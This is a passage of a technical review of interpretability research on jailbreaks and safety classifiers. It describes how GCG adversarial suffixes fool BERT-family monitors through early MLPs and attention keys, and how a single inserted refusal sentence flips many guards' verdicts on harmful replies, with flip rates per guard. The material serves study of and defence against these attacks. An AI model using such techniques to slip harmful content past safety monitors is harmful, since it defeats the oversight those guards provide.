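Paraphrases and role-play scenarios need a looser match between tokens. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) patched chat models by stretching or shrinking the original request's sequence of hidden states to the length of the jailbreak. If the original has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 20, each hidden state of the original is used at two positions. The template tokens after the request match one to one. Other matching schemes gave similar results, but none of the schemes matches tokens by meaning, so a word in the jailbreak's opening scene may receive the hidden state of an unrelated word.

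One method patches a single sparse autoencoder feature at a single token in each step, selecting the change predicted to bring the model closest to its original refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, it took six such changes on average to make the model refuse a jailbreak that had worked. Because the method searches thousands of features at every token, the set it finds may not be the only one that works.

The effective changes were mostly at the request's tokens in earlier layers and almost all at punctuation and template tokens in later layers. A guard may behave differently, but the result suggests that patching only the readout position could miss a cause that lies elsewhere in the early layers.

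### Separating attention weights from values

Patching a head's whole output restores both its attention weights and its value vectors, so it can't separate the effect of a shift in attention from the effect of changed values. Researchers can instead copy only the weights from the original run and keep the altered run's values, or do the reverse. They have to copy a full row of weights, because copying a single weight would leave a row that no longer sums to 1.

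In this invented example, a harmful word's contribution to the margin is its weight times the effect of its value vector:

| Run | Weight | Effect of the value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Altered | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Altered, with the original weight | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Altered, with the original value | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |

The alteration lowers the margin by 2.6 points. Restoring the attention weight alone recovers 0.8 points, and restoring the value alone recovers 0.6. Recovering the remaining 1.2 points requires restoring both.

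Researchers can also patch queries and keys separately. Patching only a suffix's keys changes how much weight other positions give the suffix, but not the suffix's value vectors.

### Attribution patching

Testing every component separately is slow. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 400-token prompt would take 409,600 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from the gradient of the margin:

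```
estimated change in margin ≈ (original value − altered value) · gradient of the margin
```

The formula requires one run of each text and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. Kumar and Ahuja used a version of the formula to choose their patches and found that its error was low in Llama, and that any significant errors were in the first layers. They recalculated the gradient after each patch because one change can alter the effect of the next.

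The estimate uses a linear approximation of the margin, which fails when a head is saturated. Suppose a head splits its attention between one suffix token and one harmful word, and the suffix token's attention score is higher by 5, giving it a weight of 0.993. In the original run, the neutral token in its place scored 5 lower than the harmful word and received a weight of 0.007. Restoring the original scores would therefore cut the weight by 0.99, but the gradient at 0.993 is so small that the estimated cut is only 0.07.

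A head that an attack takes over completely could therefore receive a low attribution score. Researchers can use the estimates to shortlist heads, but they should also directly patch the heads with the largest attention shifts.

### Backup components and unnatural inputs

A component can look unimportant because another compensates when it is removed. Suppose head A adds 3 to the margin, and a later head B adds nothing when A is active but 2.5 when A is zeroed. Zeroing only A lowers the margin by 0.5. Zeroing both heads lowers it by 3, which is A's full contribution.

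Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a component with an effect that comes from the intervention itself. If they set a head's output to zero, later layers may react to the unusual value rather than to the lost information, because the output is rarely zero in normal use. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts is a milder test. Kumar and Ahuja preferred patching to steering partly because steering too hard can push a model into states it never normally reaches. But a patched run still mixes activations from two texts, so one head may supply evidence of a word that is no longer in the prompt.

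### Zeroing heads in toxicity classifiers

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) call their method activation patching, but they set attention heads to zero instead of copying values from another run. They trained BERT and the closely related RoBERTa to detect toxic text, then replaced words until the classifiers failed. Next, they zeroed each of the 144 heads one at a time. On Jigsaw, a collection of human-written comments, zeroing one RoBERTa head raised accuracy on the attacked comments from 0.2% to about 71%. Heads chosen on half of the attacked comments worked equally well on the other half.

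Most of these errors were probably false alarms, which weakens the apparently strong evidence that one attention head causes them. The attack started from 583 toxic and 6,817 harmless comments and succeeded on 2,415, so at least 1,832 of the successes (76%) must have been harmless comments that RoBERTa now labelled toxic. The same head was also the most important one for detecting toxicity in ordinary comments, so switching it off would correct many false alarms without helping the classifier catch toxic comments it had missed.

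The loss of accuracy on unaltered text supports the same conclusion. Zeroing RoBERTa's two most vulnerable heads lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when 10% of the comments were toxic, but by 36.9 points when 90% were. The abstract reports a loss of at most 0.6 points, but on a test set in which about 8% of the comments were toxic.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tested Llama Guard 2 on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, roughly half of them toxic. Zeroing one head in layer 1 raised accuracy on the attacked statements by 37.3 points. Four of the five heads with the largest effect under attack were in layers 0 and 1, while the ten that mattered most for unaltered text were in layers 7 to 14. An error that starts so early might not show up in the logit lens for many layers, so there is reason to doubt that the late split in Lv and colleagues' curves marks where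 the error begins.

The Llama Guard 2 experiment did not measure how much zeroing the head worsens performance on unaltered text, so zeroing may work partly by making the classifier favour one label. The experiment also zeroed only attention heads, so it can't show whether an MLP would have mattered more.

### A two-stage circuit in BERT-type classifiers

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looked at both kinds of component. It used activation and attribution patching on four BERT-family classifiers to trace how GCG suffixes fool them. According to the abstract, all four had the same two-stage circuit, meaning a set of components that together produce the behaviour:

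1. Early MLPs at the suffix's own positions build up the adversarial signal.
2. The signal reaches the other positions through the attention keys at the suffix.

An attention map could show part of the second stage, because the keys help determine how much weight the suffix receives, but it would not show the first stage, in which the MLPs give the suffix the content that makes it effective. A researcher who saw only the map might conclude that attention had moved to the suffix and that this explained the error. Ben-Tov and colleagues showed that suffixes dominate the final tokens of chat models, but their measure also starts from what the suffix contributes through attention and does not show how that contribution arose.

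If the two stages form a chain, patching either one could restore most of the margin. Recovered fractions of 0.9 for the early MLPs and 0.9 for the keys would be consistent, because each patch interrupts the same chain at a different point. These fractions would not show that MLPs and attention contribute equally to the misjudgment.

The second stage must differ in a guard like Llama Guard, which is a causal decoder. The signal can't reach the harmful words because they come before the suffix. It can reach only the end of the suffix and the template text that follows.

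The study also found that independently optimised suffixes converged on a small set of MLP neurons with interpretable meanings. Saiyed and colleagues report something similar for sparse autoencoder features. They listed the most active features for suffixes made on different language models, then divided the number of features shared by each pair of lists by the number that appear in either list. This overlap averaged 0.36 between suffixes and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. For lists of equal length, about half the features were shared in the first case and about a sixth in the second. This is a correlation, whereas the circuit study intervened on the model.

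In the circuit study, some readable attacks written using findings about the neurons also worked on larger monitors. Suffixes don't always transfer to other models. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), none of 50 suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, changed Llama Guard 3's verdict, though some lowered its probability of "unsafe" from about 0.99 to 0.81.

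The abstract does not name the four classifiers or give the number of attacks, the number of neurons or the size of any effect. Without the recovered fractions, readers cannot judge how much of each error the circuit explains, or whether other mechanisms in the classifiers also produce the same error.

### Refusal sentences in harmful replies

Feng and colleagues intervened on larger guards, but they altered replies rather than prompts. They inserted one sentence of refusal into an otherwise unchanged harmful reply. A guard should still label the reply harmful because the dangerous content is still there.

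They started by auditing two sets of training data. WildGuard's contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, and all 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "unharmful". In the data for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labeled "harmful". The imbalance fits the way developers often collect such data, taking harmless replies from safety-trained chat models and harmful ones from models without that training. A guard trained on these examples can treat any refusal as proof that a reply is harmless and almost never be wrong.

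To see whether guards do this, they tested nine models on 282 harmful replies, using three refusal sentences and three controls. The controls announced the requested information, mentioned safety considerations or stated a fact about France. The table shows the share of harmful replies for which adding at least one of the three sentences to the start changed the verdict to "unharmful".

| Guard | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control |
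|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages include replies that the guard had already missed, which can't flip. WildGuard caught only 67% of the unaltered replies, so a refusal sentence flipped more than half of the replies WildGuard had caught. At the low end, the gap for Llama Guard 3 8B is about six replies. The control that mentions safety caused most of the control flips in both Qwen3Guard models, so it may not be fully neutral, and the true effect of the refusals on those models could be somewhat larger than the gap.

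The last two guards, both from Nvidia, were trained on data based on Aegis2. Its developers added 5,200 synthetic safe replies, many of which offer alternatives or explain the danger. The additions give a guard a wider range of safe replies to learn from, but they don't supply harmful replies that contain a refusal. The low flip rates fit the training-data explanation, although these guards also differ from WildGuard in other ways. Retraining one guard with and without such examples would better isolate their effect.

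Two further results suggest that WildGuard responds to the meaning of a refusal and not just to familiar words. The end of one refusal sentence, without the part that refuses, flipped no verdicts. A shortened refusal flipped 4.6%, the full sentence flipped 21.4%, and the full sentence with an apology flipped 37.7%.

Some guards also separately label whether a reply is a refusal. When a refusal sentence flipped the harm verdict, it also changed this label 62% of the time in WildGuard but only 19% in Qwen3Guard 8B. Classifying the reply as a refusal therefore does not fully explain the wrong harm verdict.

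### How the mask is learned

To find the components behind the shortcut, Feng and colleagues gave every attention head and every MLP neuron an on-off switch. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that an MLP computes. They froze the guard's weights and trained only the switches, which divide the guard into a kept network and a removed network. The training loss has three parts:

```
loss = 10 · error of the kept network on correct outputs
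     +  1 · error of the removed network in reproducing the flips
     + 10 · share of components removed
```

For most guards, the kept network learned from 150 ordinary replies, half of them refusals, and had to match the original guard's output. The removed network had to reproduce the wrong verdict on up to 300 cases that a refusal sentence had flipped. The last term keeps the removed network small. Each switch is fully on or off when the network runs, but the gradient calculation treats it as a smooth value between 0 and 1 because a sudden jump has no useful gradient.

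GuardReasoner needed a different comparison because its written reasoning changes along with its verdict. The comparison used two versions of the same reply, one with a refusal sentence that flipped the verdict and one with a refusal sentence that didn't. Since both versions contained a refusal, the mask had to isolate what led to the wrong verdict, not just detect a refusal.

After training, the removed components are permanently set to zero. The guard runs no slower than before, and finding each mask takes a few hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The paper's main text lists 50 passes through the training examples, but its appendix lists 30, so anyone repeating the work would need to find out which is right.

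### What masking achieves and what it costs

Averaged over seven guards, the flip rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. Feng and colleagues left out the two Nvidia guards because they had shown so little of the shortcut. The average F1 score on unaltered replies fell by only 0.3 points, which suggests almost no cost. But a guard can trade missed harm for false alarms without changing its F1 score much. The reported F1 scores and recall, the share of harmful replies caught, make it possible to work out how many of the 1,406 harmless test replies each guard flagged:

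| Guard | Components removed | Flips after masking | Harmless replies flagged before | Harmless replies flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 8.6% | 2.9% | 29 | 47 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 2.7% | 11.7% | 42 | 70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 4.3% | 8.5% | 42 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1.6% | 0.4% | 79 | 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.9% | 0.4% | 37 | 90 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.9% | 0.4% | 68 | 75 |
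| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 69 | 72 |

Both versions of Llama Guard 3 flagged more than twice as many harmless replies after masking. They also caught more harmful ones, so F1 stayed steady. The mask seems to have made these guards more likely to label replies harmful in general, which would prevent some flips even if the shortcut were still there. Llama Guard 3 8B's flip rate with refusals even fell well below its earlier rate with the controls.

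The training loss may encourage this. As Feng and colleagues write it, the target for the removed network is always a wrong "unharmful" verdict. Components that favour "unharmful" for any reply would fit that target just as well as components that respond to refusals. Including harmful replies without a refusal, which the removed network should not label "unharmful", would distinguish the two kinds of component.

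The evidence for a specific shortcut rather than a general bias is stronger in Qwen3Guard than in Llama Guard 3. In Qwen3Guard 8B, masking 0.7% of the components removed all the flips at the start of the reply and added only three false alarms, although the model had few flips before masking.

The best evidence for shared components comes from tests outside the training conditions. The masks were trained only on refusals at the start of a reply, but the average flip rate also fell from 7.7% to 2.3% for refusals in the middle and from 12.2% to 2.8% for those at the end. If each position had its own mechanism, a mask trained on one would probably have had little effect at the others. On BeaverTails, which was not used to train the masks, the rate for refusals at the start fell from 17.0% to 4.0%.

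The guards could also still recognise real refusals. In the five that label refusals separately, the share recognised fell only from 98.9% to 96.9%. The shortcut must therefore be at least partly separate from the components that recognise refusals.

These results don't map the mechanism, because a mask lists components without showing which ones detect the refusal, which carry the signal to the readout position or which shift the verdict. The list may also be long. WildGuard is built on Mistral 7B, which has 1,024 heads and about 459,000 MLP neurons, so its mask removes about five heads and 39,000 neurons. Some of these may be in the mask by chance, and Feng and colleagues report no comparison with the same number of randomly chosen components.

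### Comparing the roles of attention and MLPs

Feng and colleagues trained separate masks for WildGuard's heads and neurons, which gives some idea of what each contributes:

| Mask | Heads removed | Neurons removed | Flips | F1 on unaltered replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 37.7% | 75.9 |
| Heads only | 11.0% | 0% | 16.0% | 76.5 |
| Neurons only | 0% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 41.6 |
| Both | 0.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 76.3 |

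Removing heads alone prevented more than half of the flips without lowering F1, so attention plays a part. With the neuron-only mask, WildGuard caught only 30% of the unaltered harmful replies, which left few correct verdicts to flip and makes the mask's apparent advantage misleading. Removing both heads and neurons worked best, and it required removing far fewer heads than the heads-only mask did.

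These figures can't show what share of the error each component causes. Each mask came from its own training run and may have removed different components, and removing a head that only carries a signal from an MLP can stop the error even though the head isn't its source. The Gamma-Guard ablation can't separate the causes either, because the gain from its attention correction came on top of the gain from an adapter that had already changed the embeddings.

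According to the BERT-family study, MLPs create the signal and attention then spreads it. The masks don't test this order, and their results fit the reverse equally well, with heads first gathering the words of the refusal and later MLPs turning them into evidence for "unharmful". The reverse order is plausible for a refusal, because its effect on WildGuard grew as the sentence became more complete. A GCG suffix, by contrast, is often a string of unrelated fragments that may work token by token.

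Patching could test which of the two explanations holds for WildGuard. Researchers would run the classifier on a harmful reply with an inserted refusal, and again with a neutral sentence of the same token length in its place. They would then copy the early MLP outputs at the inserted sentence from the neutral run into the refusal run. If the signal starts in those MLPs, the verdict should return to "harmful" and attention to the inserted sentence should fall back towards its level in the neutral run. If attention heads have to gather information about the refusal first, that patch should have little effect, and patching MLPs at later positions and in later layers should have more.
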